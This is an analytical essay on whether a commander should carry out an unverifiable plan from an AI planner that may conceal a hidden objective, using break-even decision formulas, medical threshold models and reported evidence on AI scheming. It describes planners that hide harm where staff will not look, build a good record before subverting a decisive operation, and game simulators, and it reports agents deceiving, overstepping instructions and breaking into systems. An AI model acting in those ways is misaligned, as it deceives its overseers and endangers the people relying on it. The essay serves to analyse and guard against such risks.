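# Whether to carry out a military plan no one can verify when its AI planner may have hidden objectives

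## What is the decision, and why can checking the plan not settle it?

Armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence to draft battle plans. So far, trained officers can read these plans and find the mistakes. Deciding whether to carry out a plan becomes harder once officers can no longer do this because the planner has become more capable than they are. A plan is *unverifiable* if the people who must approve it cannot establish its merit by inspection, explanation or simulation before acting. Such a plan may be far better than anything they could devise, or it may serve an aim that the planner conceals.

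Suppose an enemy army has cut off a port city whose garrison has food for three weeks. The commander of the relief force has two plans. The first, written by staff officers, is to advance along the coast road, open a corridor, and hold it for about ten days, long enough to bring out the wounded and part of the population. Everyone at headquarters can follow it, and similar operations have gone roughly as expected. This is the *understood plan*, and its value is modest but known. The second, written by an AI planner, would move two of the three divisions away from the port, leave the main supply depot unguarded for four days, and fire most of the air force's long-range missiles at a rail junction that no intelligence officer considers important. The planner forecasts that the siege will collapse within a week. Most of its last thirty plans, all for smaller operations, worked, several in ways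 the staff had thought impossible. Both plans need ships that must load by six the next morning. The next chance comes five days later, when the garrison will be weaker.

The commander can execute the opaque plan, carry out the understood one instead, or wait for the later sailing and use the five days to learn more. The commander can also execute only part of the opaque plan, such as by sending one division and holding back the missiles, but nobody at headquarters can be sure that it would still work.

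The commander does not know whether the plan is sound, honestly mistaken, or subverted. If it is honestly mistaken, the planner is trying to relieve the port but has misjudged the enemy, as human planners do. If it is subverted, it serves a *hidden objective* at the commander's expense. A hidden objective is an aim that the planner pursues and conceals, and that the people it serves would never have given it. Honest mistakes can fall anywhere in a plan, including places where a staff officer will notice them, but a planner that subverts a plan has a strong reason to put the harm where the staff will not look. Yet a planner with a hidden objective may still produce a sound plan for the port if relieving it does not hinder that objective, so doubts about the planner are separate from doubts about this plan.

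Three ideas from decision theory help to state the problem. A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, so a commander who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the plan is subverted has a credence of 0.1 in subversion. *Expected value* is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its credence. Suppose, ignoring honest mistakes for now, that the understood plan is worth zero and the opaque plan would gain 10 units if sound and lose 50 if subverted. At a credence of 0.1 in subversion, the opaque plan's expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which favours executing it. At a credence of 0.2, it is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, which favours refusing. *Irreversibility* is the degree to which an act uses up options that no later decision can restore. The air force cannot get back missiles it has fired, but refusing also closes options, since nobody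 can relieve a city that has already fallen.

### A dilemma about means

*Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) argues that some AI military plans will be better than any general's, because AI systems can detect patterns too faint for people to see and, by playing against themselves, explore strategies that no human tradition would suggest. The same process makes those plans hard to follow, since officers judge a plan by familiar principles, historical analogies and clear chains of cause and effect. The more original the strategy, the less of it a commander will understand at the time. Asking the AI to explain a plan does not help much, because it may give a plausible story that has little to do with the computation behind the plan. Commanders must then either act on advice they do not understand or reject it and risk defeat by an enemy who accepts such advice.

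Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, states the second half of the dilemma far more strongly, arguing that any military that keeps people in the loop, or even on the loop as supervisors, will lose, at least once AI matches humans at every cognitive task. But Lacey's argument about systems that surpass humans at everything assumes that they "remain aligned", meaning that they keep pursuing the aims of those they serve. The commander outside the port doesn't know whether that assumption holds.

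Others question whether machines make such plans at all. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) reply to Hill and Blair that the language models tested at the US Army War College could not calculate reliably, reason about geography or remember enough to plan a campaign. That fairly described the models of 2025, but the objection is about when the dilemma will arrive. Wilcox and Metcalf themselves expect the technology to improve and the dilemmas of judgment to remain.

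Hill and Blair's first main example is from 1863, during the American Civil War, when the Union general Ulysses S. Grant had stalled before the Confederate stronghold of Vicksburg. He decided to abandon his supply lines, march his army between two enemy forces and attack the city from the rear. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman thought the plan reckless and predicted defeat, but he did his part anyway, and Vicksburg fell. Their second main example is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go. Go masters first thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be pivotal.

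In both cases the doubt was about means. Sherman questioned Grant's judgment but had no reason to question his loyalty. Hill and Blair note that Sherman "knew and trusted his superior" and draw a lesson about trust earned through results, but Sherman's trust also rested on knowing which side Grant was on. Had the campaign failed, he would have thought Grant a poor general, not a Confederate agent. AlphaGo's aim was even clearer, because its makers had trained it to win at Go and everyone watching knew what a win was. Without that shared knowledge of the aim, the examples are much less persuasive, since there is less reason to trust a baffling move when the player may want to lose.

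These examples are also subject to selection bias. People remember Vicksburg and Move 37 because the strange choice worked, while strange choices that ended in disaster do not become lessons about trust. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) suggests that even at Vicksburg, Grant may have been gambling under political pressure, and points out that neither general had an independent measure of the plan's chances.

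### Why a good record is weak evidence for a plan

The planner's thirty earlier plans give the commander some measure of its reliability, but Pfaff explains why such a record helps least where it is most needed. When a system labels a shape in an image as a tank, an analyst can check the label against the sensor data. After enough checks, the army knows how often to believe the system. An analyst can't check a plan this way because the events that would confirm it haven't happened yet.

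Even the outcome does not show whether carrying out the plan was the right decision, because a failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation, a pattern in the data unconnected with the real cause of success. Pfaff recalls an image classifier that seemed excellent at telling huskies from wolves until researchers found that it was responding to snow in the background.

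It takes many campaigns to learn from results alone whether one planner is better than another. If the staff's own plans succeed five times in ten and the AI planner's succeed six times in ten, the AI planner is clearly worth having, even though it still fails four times in ten. An army would have to fight about 150 comparable campaigns to establish that advantage from wins and losses, with a 5 percent risk of a false positive and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. The commander has thirty results, from smaller operations against an enemy who has since had time to learn.

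More information does not always resolve the uncertainty. Pfaff borrows from John Kay and Mervyn King a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data helps to find, and mysteries, such as an enemy's intentions, where a person may have the right answer without being able to tell that it is right. Relevant new information can even widen the range of probabilities that a staff has to take seriously, which statisticians call dilation. Sometimes a machine's output looks bad but is a good idea. Pfaff asks of such cases, "How would one know?", and the commander faces the same question.

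This argument holds even if the planner has no hidden objective. If the commander accepts that it may have one, the record loses value in a second way. A loyal planner would produce thirty good plans, but so would a planner waiting for an operation that mattered to its hidden objective, because bad plans would have lost it the commander's confidence before that operation came. The commander can use the record, cautiously, to discount the forecast for honest mistakes, but it is much less useful for telling which kind of planner produced it.

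Simulation has a related weakness, because its results depend on how accurately it models the enemy. Wilcox and Metcalf warn that simulations built on bad or missing data lead to wrong conclusions. If the opaque plan relies on an enemy weakness that the model omits, it will do badly in simulation and well in the field. A planner that has information about the simulator can also write a plan that does well in simulation and badly in the field.

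Wilcox and Metcalf describe how inspection can fail without any deceit. In July 2025 they ran a wargame about the Pacific in which one team of staff officers could consult Donovan, a planning assistant that ran the language model GPT-4o. Donovan's first recommendation ignored resource limits, but it looked valid, and the team built its thinking around it. The officers discovered the flaw thirty minutes into play. Even then, one of them deferred to the software: "The machine said it was okay." This is a single anecdote about a model from 2024, and Wilcox and Metcalf present it only as that. Still, the officers were competent and the flaw was ordinary and unconcealed, yet they found it only by carrying out the plan, which in a wargame meant losing half an hour.

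### What the Air Force trials could check

The US Air Force has published figures that seem to be evidence against this. Since 2025 it has run two-week trials in Las Vegas, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which software teams build planning tools and military crews test them in simulated combat.

In DASH-2, held in July 2025, the tools had to choose the best available weapon for an identified target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that they produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff took about sixteen minutes to produce three. Some of the tools' options would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the trials, described the errors as subtle, along the lines of overlooking which sensor suits the weather. The official account,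 the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports that the tools were as accurate as humans and that a single change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. The two accounts are compatible because the human crews also made mistakes.

Officers were in a good position to catch such errors. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons in a fight, trying the tools in 45-minute simulations. They told the developers, who often sat beside them, what was wrong. The software often displayed reasons for its rankings, which made the crews more confident. That did little harm here because the crews knew enough about the weapons to judge the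 rankings themselves.

DASH-3 followed in September 2025 with a task closer to actual planning, which was to produce whole courses of action that accounted for risk, fuel, timing, force mix and flight routes. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an Air Force account, reports that the machines took less than a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, while people took around 19 minutes and 48 percent of their options passed. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) adds that the 97 percent came from a single vendor, which had cleaned and translated the data before running its software on the problem. Weather entered the simulation only when organisers added it by hand. One officer who took part called some of the outputs "80% solutions", good foundations that people still had to finish.

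Fewer than half of the options that human crews produced under time pressure would have worked, yet the Air Force could tell which ones. Checking a plan was easier than devising it because a person can check fuel, timing and routes one at a time. The commander outside the port has no such list, because no officer can look up whether a siege will collapse once a particular rail junction is gone. A viability score also doesn't measure loyalty. A subverted plan could score 100 percent, because a plan to bomb the wrong bridge can still give the aircraft enough fuel.

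Later trials have moved to harder problems, with fewer published numbers. In May 2026 the Air Force chained three AI functions into one workflow that identified objects, matched forces against them and proposed courses of action. One participant reported completing five or six taskings in the time one used to take, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), but the analysis of the data was still under way. In June, without waiting for that analysis, the Pentagon launched Agent Network. Richards and Arrington describe it as a system that continuously scans intelligence and turns it into options for commanders within seconds, while people select the targets.

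*DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the Air Force's own account of its latest DASH experiment, written by Henley, contains no viability score. It quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, as saying the trials are moving towards ambiguous problems in which officers must weigh trade-offs "when there is no perfect answer". A percentage of valid options is hard even to define for such problems, and an officer who cannot grade the plan has to assess the AI that wrote it.

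## How likely must subversion be before refusing is better?

Assessing the AI gives the commander, at best, an estimate of the probability *p* that this particular plan is subverted. Suppose headquarters settles on 5 percent. Whether that is low enough to justify carrying out the plan depends on what the army stands to gain and lose.

Let G be the gain over the understood plan if the opaque plan is sound, and L the loss against the understood plan if it is subverted. With the understood plan again at zero and honest mistakes left aside for the moment, the opaque plan brings G with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p. Executing it is better than refusing when

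(1 − p) × G > p × L

Collecting the terms in p gives G > p × (G + L), and dividing by G + L gives the *break-even probability*, the value of p at which executing and refusing have equal expected value:

break-even probability = G / (G + L)

The commander should execute the plan if the probability of subversion is below the break-even probability, and refuse if it is above. Suppose that lifting the siege is worth 10 units more than holding a corridor for ten days, and that a subverted plan would mean a loss of 100 units, because the army would lose two divisions and the depot as well as the port. With G = 10 and L = 100, the break-even probability is 10/110, or 9.1 percent. Headquarters' figure of 5 percent is lower, so on these figures the commander should execute the plan.

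Only the ratio of G to L matters, so the commander doesn't need to know what a unit is. The commander only has to judge how many successes of this kind would make up for one such disaster. In the basic case that number is ten, so the commander should execute the plan if it is more than ten times as likely to be sound as subverted.

Near the threshold, estimating p more precisely adds little expected value. Each extra percentage point of p lowers the plan's expected value by 1.1 units, so the plan is worth 1.2 units when p is 8 percent and −1 when p is 10 percent. A commander who is unsure which of those estimates is right loses only about one unit in expectation by choosing wrongly. The actual outcome can still be severe, because an army that carries out the plan either gains 10 units or loses 100.

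### The treatment threshold in medicine

Pauker and Kassirer published this calculation in 1975 for a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient without knowing whether the patient has the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the derivation. The benefit B is how much better off a sick patient is with the treatment than without it, and the harm H is how much worse off a healthy patient is with it. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds H / (B + H). If G replaces B and L replaces H, the commander should execute the plan when the probability that it is sound exceeds L / (G + L). In the basic case that threshold is 90.9 percent, which is equivalent to the 9.1 percent threshold for subversion.

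Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added the option of testing first. This produces two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats at once above the upper one, and tests in between. The later sailing gives the commander a similar middle option.

The medical work also shows how much a threshold depends on values. Djulbegovic and colleagues took a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban in patients who had already had a clot. The drug cut the rate of new clots from 7.1 to 1.3 percent, a relative reduction of 81 percent, and they put the added risk of major bleeding at 4.8 percent. For a patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking if the risk of another clot is above 5.9 percent (0.048 divided by 0.812). The threshold drops to 0.3 percent for a patient who would accept 22 bleeds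 to avoid one clot. The thresholds differ by a factor of about twenty even if both patients agree on every fact in the trial.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the original formula works only if the probability and the values are independent of each other. If doctors define the disease by the event that the treatment is meant to prevent, they count that event twice. For rivaroxaban, this mistake yields an absurd threshold of 83 percent. A military staff could easily make the same mistake by defining a subverted plan as one that ends in disaster, because bad luck and honest error would then enter both p and L. For the formula to work, the staff has to define subversion by the planner's aim.

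Independence can also fail because the planner may choose which operation to subvert. If it is waiting for one that matters to its hidden objective, it is likely to pick one with a large L, whereas in medicine, how much a wrong treatment would hurt a patient doesn't determine who gets the disease. The commander therefore can't combine a value of p that seemed right for thirty small operations with the L of a large one.

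### How honest mistakes lower the threshold

A loyal planner can also be wrong. Suppose that one in five of its plans that look sound fails, and that each such failure costs 10. The value of trusting a loyal planner then falls from 10 to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Replacing G with 6 gives a break-even probability of 6/106, or 5.7 percent. A commander who thinks subversion is 7 percent likely should therefore refuse the plan, although the uncorrected calculation favored executing it.

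The harm from an honest failure matters as much as its frequency. If one plan in five still failed but each failure meant a loss of 40, the value of a loyal plan would be 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0, and the break-even probability would also be zero. The commander would then have no reason to execute even if the planner were certainly loyal. The record of thirty plans gives a rough error rate. The figure of 10 for success is less reliable, because it comes from the planner's own forecast and a planner with a hidden objective would have reason to inflate it.

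### When the understood plan is failing

The calculation so far assumes that the understood plan is safe. Suppose instead that enemy artillery now covers the coast road, and the staff expect an advance along it to lose a brigade and fail to reach the port. On the original scale, the understood plan is now worth −40. The opaque plan is still worth 10 if sound and −100 if subverted, so choosing it over the understood plan now gains 50 rather than 10 if it is sound, and loses 60 rather than 100 if it is subverted. The break-even probability of subversion rises from 9.1 to 45 percent.

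The planner is no more trustworthy than before, yet the commander may now accept almost an even chance of subversion. The general form of the rule makes the reason visible:

break-even probability = (sound − alternative) / (sound − subverted)

Here "sound" and "subverted" are the values of the opaque plan's outcome in each case, and "alternative" is the value of the best understood plan's outcome. The denominator stays at 110, so each unit the alternative falls raises the threshold by 0.9 percentage points. Honest mistakes also matter much less now. Including them lowers the threshold only from 45 to 43 percent, because even a failure valued at −10 is better than the alternative at −40.

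Doctors reason this way. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so clinicians may treat it even when it is not very likely. But they want to be nearly certain that a suspicious spot on the lung is cancer before giving chemotherapy.

But anyone who wants to gamble can argue that the alternative is worse. On 5 September 1941 the Japanese emperor questioned his chiefs of staff about a war with the United States. According to *Memoirs of Prince Konoye*, which Konoye wrote within months of resigning as prime minister that October, the navy's chief of staff, Nagano, compared Japan to a gravely ill patient. Without an operation the patient risked a gradual decline, while an operation would be extremely dangerous but offered some hope. Nagano wanted the operation only if diplomacy failed. In his statement to the imperial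 conference the next day, *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano* (1941), he said that oil stocks were falling daily, American forces were growing at great speed, and delay "can prove disastrous". He also admitted that Japan had no means of subjugating its enemy by invasion or of breaking its will to fight.

This calculation had the same form as the one that produced the 45 percent, but its inputs were flawed. BU Today's *POV*, a commentary written for the 75th anniversary of Pearl Harbor, observes that Roosevelt was demanding withdrawal from Japan's overseas holdings and that Tokyo "could not conceive of retreat". Japan's leaders compared war only with slow decline because they had already ruled out withdrawal, which was better than either. The expected gain from war was also doubtful. Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, finds that they overestimated their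 own martial prowess and underestimated the resolve of an aroused American society. When the army's chief of staff promised to finish operations in the South Pacific in about three months, the emperor, by Konoye's account, replied that the same general had once promised to settle the war in China in one month and that it had now lasted four years.

Leaving out an option can change the decision about the port. Suppose a negotiated evacuation would save the garrison and the civilians but give up the city, and is worth −15. If the staff leave it out because nobody wants to propose it, the best alternative to the opaque plan is worth −40 and the threshold is 45 percent. If they include it, the best alternative is worth −15 and the threshold falls to 25/110, or 23 percent. A commander who thinks subversion is 30 percent likely would then evacuate instead of carrying out the plan.

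Even when every option is considered, the people deciding may not bear the losses they are weighing. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, model leaders who care only about staying in office and whose support depends on how a war turns out. When the expected outcome is bad enough to remove them, a somewhat worse one hurts them little more, but a much better one would keep them in office. They will then choose a gamble even if it doesn't improve the average outcome for the country. An older argument by Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, relies on leaders knowing things that citizens do not, but Goemans and Fey show that the incentive to gamble remains when everyone has the same information.

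Their evidence is Germany's decision on 9 January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, which its leaders knew would probably bring the United States into the war. They had refused political reform, so they needed the spoils of victory to reward the population for its sacrifices, and they expected a disappointing peace to end their rule. Britain's leaders could reward their population with the vote instead. Goemans and Fey trace the mechanism in only one case because leaders' expectations are hard to measure in enough wars for a statistical test.

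The break-even formula shows how far such an incentive can distort a decision. Suppose a government would fall whether the port operation ended at −40 or −100. For the people in that government, L is zero and the break-even probability is 100 percent, so they would execute even a plan that was almost certainly subverted. The commander can therefore rely on the higher threshold only if the estimate of −40 meets three conditions. It has to measure the loss to the country, come from people other than the planner and those who want its plan carried out, and describe the best of all the courses open to the army, including humiliating ones.

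### Accuracy, alignment and reach

The break-even formula treats the planner as either loyal or subversive in a given plan. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed account of when to hand a decision to an agent whose aims may differ from one's own. It separates the agent's accuracy (how good its beliefs are), its value alignment (how closely it wants what the principal wants), and its reach (which options and problems it has access to). A highly accurate agent with slightly different aims may be worth using, as people use financial advisers despite fees they would rather not pay.

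How much alignment is enough depends on how many decisions one hands over. If the agent, Bob, has exactly the same aims as the principal, Alice, and only their beliefs differ, then Alice should be willing to delegate every possible decision to Bob if and only if she *totally trusts* him. Herrmann and colleagues draw on an earlier theorem by Dorst and others for this result. Total trust means that whenever Alice learns that Bob expects a quantity X to be at least t, she comes to expect at least t herself, or E[X | Bob's expectation of X ≥ t] ≥ t. This must hold for every quantity X and every level t, and few people trust anyone to that degree on every subject.

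Delegating everything becomes even harder if Bob's aims may differ too. Suppose Alice learned exactly what Bob believes and wants, and they still disagreed about which of two acts was better. If a decision offered only those two acts, delegating it to Bob would give her the one she considers worse. She can therefore delegate every possible decision only if no such pair of acts exists, which requires the two of them to be almost perfectly aligned.

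Delegating only one kind of decision is different, because the pairs on which Alice and Bob disagree may never come up. A planner that shares all the army's aims except one could be safe to use for relieving ports if that one aim has nothing to do with ports. This is a reason not to demand perfect alignment, but it is weaker when the planner's objective is hidden. Alice can confine Bob to harmless decisions if she has some idea where they disagree, but the commander doesn't know which operations bear on the planner's hidden aim.

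Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Alice can open it and take what is inside, or leave it shut and get nothing. By herself she opens it, since the average is 2. Bob can first look into another box and learn one amount that is not in Alice's. If he wanted exactly what she wants, he would leave her box shut after seeing the 8, because −5 and 3 average −1. Otherwise he would open it. She would then get 2.33 on average.

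Bob's aims are slightly off, however. He values an opened box either at Alice's payoff plus 4 or at her payoff minus 3, and she thinks the two equally likely. If he adds 4, he opens the box whatever he has seen, so his extra information is wasted and she gets 2.00, as she would alone. If he subtracts 3, he opens it only after seeing the −5. He then misses some boxes that she would have wanted opened, and she gets 1.83. The average of the two is 1.92, a little less than 2.00, so Alice should keep the decision. (The paper prints a score for Bob that does not match its own table of cases, but the verdict is the same.)

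The break-even formula can be applied to the example if Alice is unsure whether Bob is fully aligned or misaligned in this mild way. She gains 0.33 if he is aligned and loses 0.08 if he is not, so the break-even probability of misalignment is 80 percent. If the misaligned Bob instead wants her to lose, he opens the box only after seeing the 8. She then loses 0.33 on average, which leaves her 2.33 worse off than if she had decided alone, and the break-even probability drops to 12.5 percent. Bob has the same information in both versions, but in the second he uses it to make her lose. The planner outside the port resembles the second Bob more than the first whenever its hidden objective requires the army to lose.

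Reach can outweigh all this. In another of their examples, Alice has three boxes, worth 0.67 on average if she decides sensibly which to open. Bob has the same beliefs and aims but can also open two better boxes, and his average is 1.90. Alice would be better off using him even if he charged her 1 each time. Most of the opaque plan's promise comes from reach, since no staff officer would have thought of the plan. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that reach can also make things much worse. The authority to move two divisions and fire the air force's missiles makes the good outcome possible but also determines how large L is.

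Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties are expected-value maximisers with consistent beliefs and preferences. They accept that this is rarely true, and that neural networks may have preferences that are circular or change with context. They argue that the results still provide a benchmark, and that if delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment even from a transparent and rational agent, an opaque one can hardly be easier to trust. Their method of comparing scores covers only choices between accepting and refusing a gamble. More important for the commander, Alice starts with probabilities for what Bob believes and wants, and Bob doesn't try to influence those probabilities in any of the examples. A planner that conceals its aim is trying to influence the commander's.

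Alice could also use trial and error to learn whether to delegate. Herrmann and colleagues simulated a principal who repeatedly chooses whether to delegate, gradually favouring the option with better results while still trying the other. The principal reliably found the right policy when the payoffs varied little. But Herrmann and colleagues think calculation is better suited to decisions that are made once or have very large effects, because higher stakes leave less room to learn from mistakes. The port operation will happen once, and its payoffs vary widely. Past payoffs also wouldn't reveal a planner that was waiting for a later opportunity to act on hidden objectives.

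### Which inputs move the threshold most

*A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* (Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, 1999) revisits Pauker and Kassirer's work after nearly 25 years and points out that the method can be useful even when nobody can establish the benefits, costs and probabilities exactly. An analyst can vary each input and see whether the decision changes. Varying the inputs from the basic case gives the following results for the port.

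| Change to the basic case | G | L | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 9.1% |
| Loyal plans fail one time in five, at a cost of 10 | 6 | 100 | 5.7% |
| Gain twice as large | 20 | 100 | 16.7% |
| Loss twice as large | 10 | 200 | 4.8% |
| Loss ten times as large | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Understood plan worth −15 | 25 | 85 | 23% |
| Understood plan worth −40 | 50 | 60 | 45% |

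Within the range of an ordinary operation, the quality of the alternative affects the threshold most, because a worse alternative raises G and lowers L at the same time. But staff officers can at least debate the alternative using maps and supply tables, and the value of relieving one port is limited, whereas L has no natural upper limit. Two reasonable officers might differ by a factor of ten over how bad a subverted plan could be, which is enough to move the threshold from 9 percent to 1 percent.

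The damage could extend beyond the port. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers a way to think about how large the loss could be. Like the break-even formula, its definition compares an AI agent's results with what would have happened without the agent. It also uses a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. Marklund et al. argue that such a course is typically far worse than doing without the agent, because it undoes what people have built up. On this view, a planner could cause an enormous loss without being hostile, just by using the means it has been given to pursue something else. The commander should therefore estimate L from what the plan puts at the planner's disposal, including the undefended depot and whatever the missing missiles were protecting, and not from the value of the port.

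Alignment testing does not put an upper limit on L either. Good test results may justify a lower p, but not a smaller L. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) shows that in simple mathematical models, catastrophic outcomes remain possible even when developers can enforce strong guarantees about an AI's values. It does not show how probable those outcomes are, because that depends on how likely training is to produce each set of values, which the paper does not try to estimate.

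When the survival of the state is at stake, no formula supplies L. Gouvernet and colleagues list finite benefit and finite cost of treatment among the medical model's assumptions. If a government treats conquest as infinitely bad, any chance of subversion above zero rules out the opaque plan. But the government would also have to rule out the understood plan if that carried any risk of conquest, and would then have no way to choose. Any large finite number avoids this problem, but choosing one is a political judgment about how many lost ports or provinces would be as bad as the end of the state. Gouvernet and colleagues note that people accept this kind of averaging more readily in health programmes for whole populations than for a single patient, and a state deciding about its own survival is in the position of the single patient. Whether expected value should govern such a choice remains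 open.

The exact size of L matters less when both plans could lead to the same catastrophe. Suppose the understood plan also carries a 5 percent chance that the state falls, and that a sound opaque plan would remove this danger while a subverted one would bring the state down. The break-even probability of subversion is 5.9 percent if the fall of the state counts as −1,000 and 5.1 percent if it counts as −10,000, and it approaches 5 percent as the loss grows further. The commander can compare the two chances of catastrophe and nearly ignore how bad it would be. If the understood plan carried no such danger, the same two valuations would give thresholds of 1 percent and 0.1 percent. The choice can therefore depend on whether the state would really be at risk without the opaque plan, and people in a desperate position will readily say that it would be, as Nagano's patient illustrates.

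## How likely is it that this planner, in this plan, serves another aim?

The break-even formula needs a value for p, the probability that this plan is subverted, and so far headquarters has only guessed one. That probability is the product of two others. The first, *h*, is the credence that the planner has a hidden objective at all. The second, *s*, is the chance that a planner with a hidden objective would use this particular plan to serve it:

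p = h × s

Estimating h and s requires different evidence. The value of h depends only on the planner, so it is the same whether the planner is routing fuel trucks or relieving a city. The value of s also depends on how far spoiling the operation would advance the hidden objective, how likely the staff are to notice, and whether a better opportunity may come later.

| | s = 1% (minor supply plan) | s = 30% | s = 80% (decisive operation) |
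|---|---|---|---|
| h = 2% | 0.02% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| h = 10% | 0.1% | 3% | 8% |
| h = 25% | 0.25% | 7.5% | 20% |

In the basic case the commander should refuse if p is above 9.1 percent, or above 5.7 percent after allowing for honest mistakes. With h at 10 percent, p rises from 0.1 percent for a minor plan to 8 percent for a decisive one, even with no new information about the planner.

### Why published figures for misalignment do not give h

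People who work on AI have mostly put numbers on dangers other than this one. The newsletter The Peak reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sees a more than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. That estimate covers every system built in those ten years, so the catastrophe could happen even if this planner were loyal. This planner could also have a hidden objective that never leads to such a catastrophe. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, has said publicly that developers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", according to Fortune (2026). His statement is a good reason not to set h near zero, but it doesn't provide a value for h.

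Incident rates vary enormously with which runs are counted. After Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents, or about one for every 120 million transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent, in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had no chance to break into anything. In the AISI test, internet access was deliberately switched on and the model ran without its usual safeguards. These rates mostly reflect how much opportunity the model had to misbehave, and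 nothing in either set resembles command of two divisions.

Developers also publish overall risk ratings. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of the security incidents. But this rating combines the chances that a model is misaligned, that its misalignment leads to a catastrophe, and that safeguards fail to stop it. Anthropic can watch a model's work inside the company and shut it down, while the commander has no comparable safeguard once the air force has fired its missiles. A planner that poses a low risk to its developer could therefore still pose a serious risk to the army.

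### The evidence on hidden objectives up to late 2026

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives an early estimate of something close to h. It puts the probability of scheming, in which an AI performs well in training in order to gain power later for itself or for other AIs, at about 25 percent. That estimate applies only to a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and was trained with the ordinary methods of the time on varied, long, real-world tasks. A commander who thinks the planner has a 60 percent chance of meeting those conditions would get about 15 percent from scheming, plus something for hidden objectives that arise in other ways.

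Carlsmith's main argument is that training could easily produce a schemer, an AI that performs well in order to gain power. If performing well in training is a good way to gain power, an AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to do it, whereas the benign goals that lead to good performance are much more specific. But he points out that scheming may not serve the AI's goals, since training might keep changing them however well it performs. Schemers also have to work out when to deceive, and training may penalise that extra effort. He thought fairly simple measures might reduce the risk, and that more capable models would increase it.

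In 2023 the concern that an AI system might secretly serve another aim was almost entirely theoretical. Since then researchers have collected plenty of evidence that AI systems deceive people, but very little that they do so to pursue hidden long-term goals. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to complete hard tasks, or to make it look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, however,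 METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both overstepped and deceived, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence from its logs. The absence of better-hidden cases is only mildly reassuring, because a list of known incidents can't include those that nobody noticed.

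Anthropic's own diagnosis of the break-ins fits this pattern. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* says that agents "need no independent agenda to cause damage". Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe agents that covertly changed code or helped users commit fraud in simulated high-stakes settings. Because the settings were simulated, these results are better evidence of what models can do than of how often they would do it in the field.

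At the port, it matters whether the planner is prone to ordinary misbehaviour or is concealing a long-term aim. A planner that only wants good ratings has a modest hidden objective. It would exaggerate its forecast or write a plan that scores well on the staff's measures, which could lose the army a battle, but it has no reason to want the army destroyed. It would also cheat on small plans, where officers have a chance of catching it, whereas a planner with a long-term aim has a reason to behave well on them. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is good evidence that the first kind of planner is becoming rarer, but much weaker evidence about the second kind, which would also stop cheating once it had learned that cheating makes people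 trust it less.

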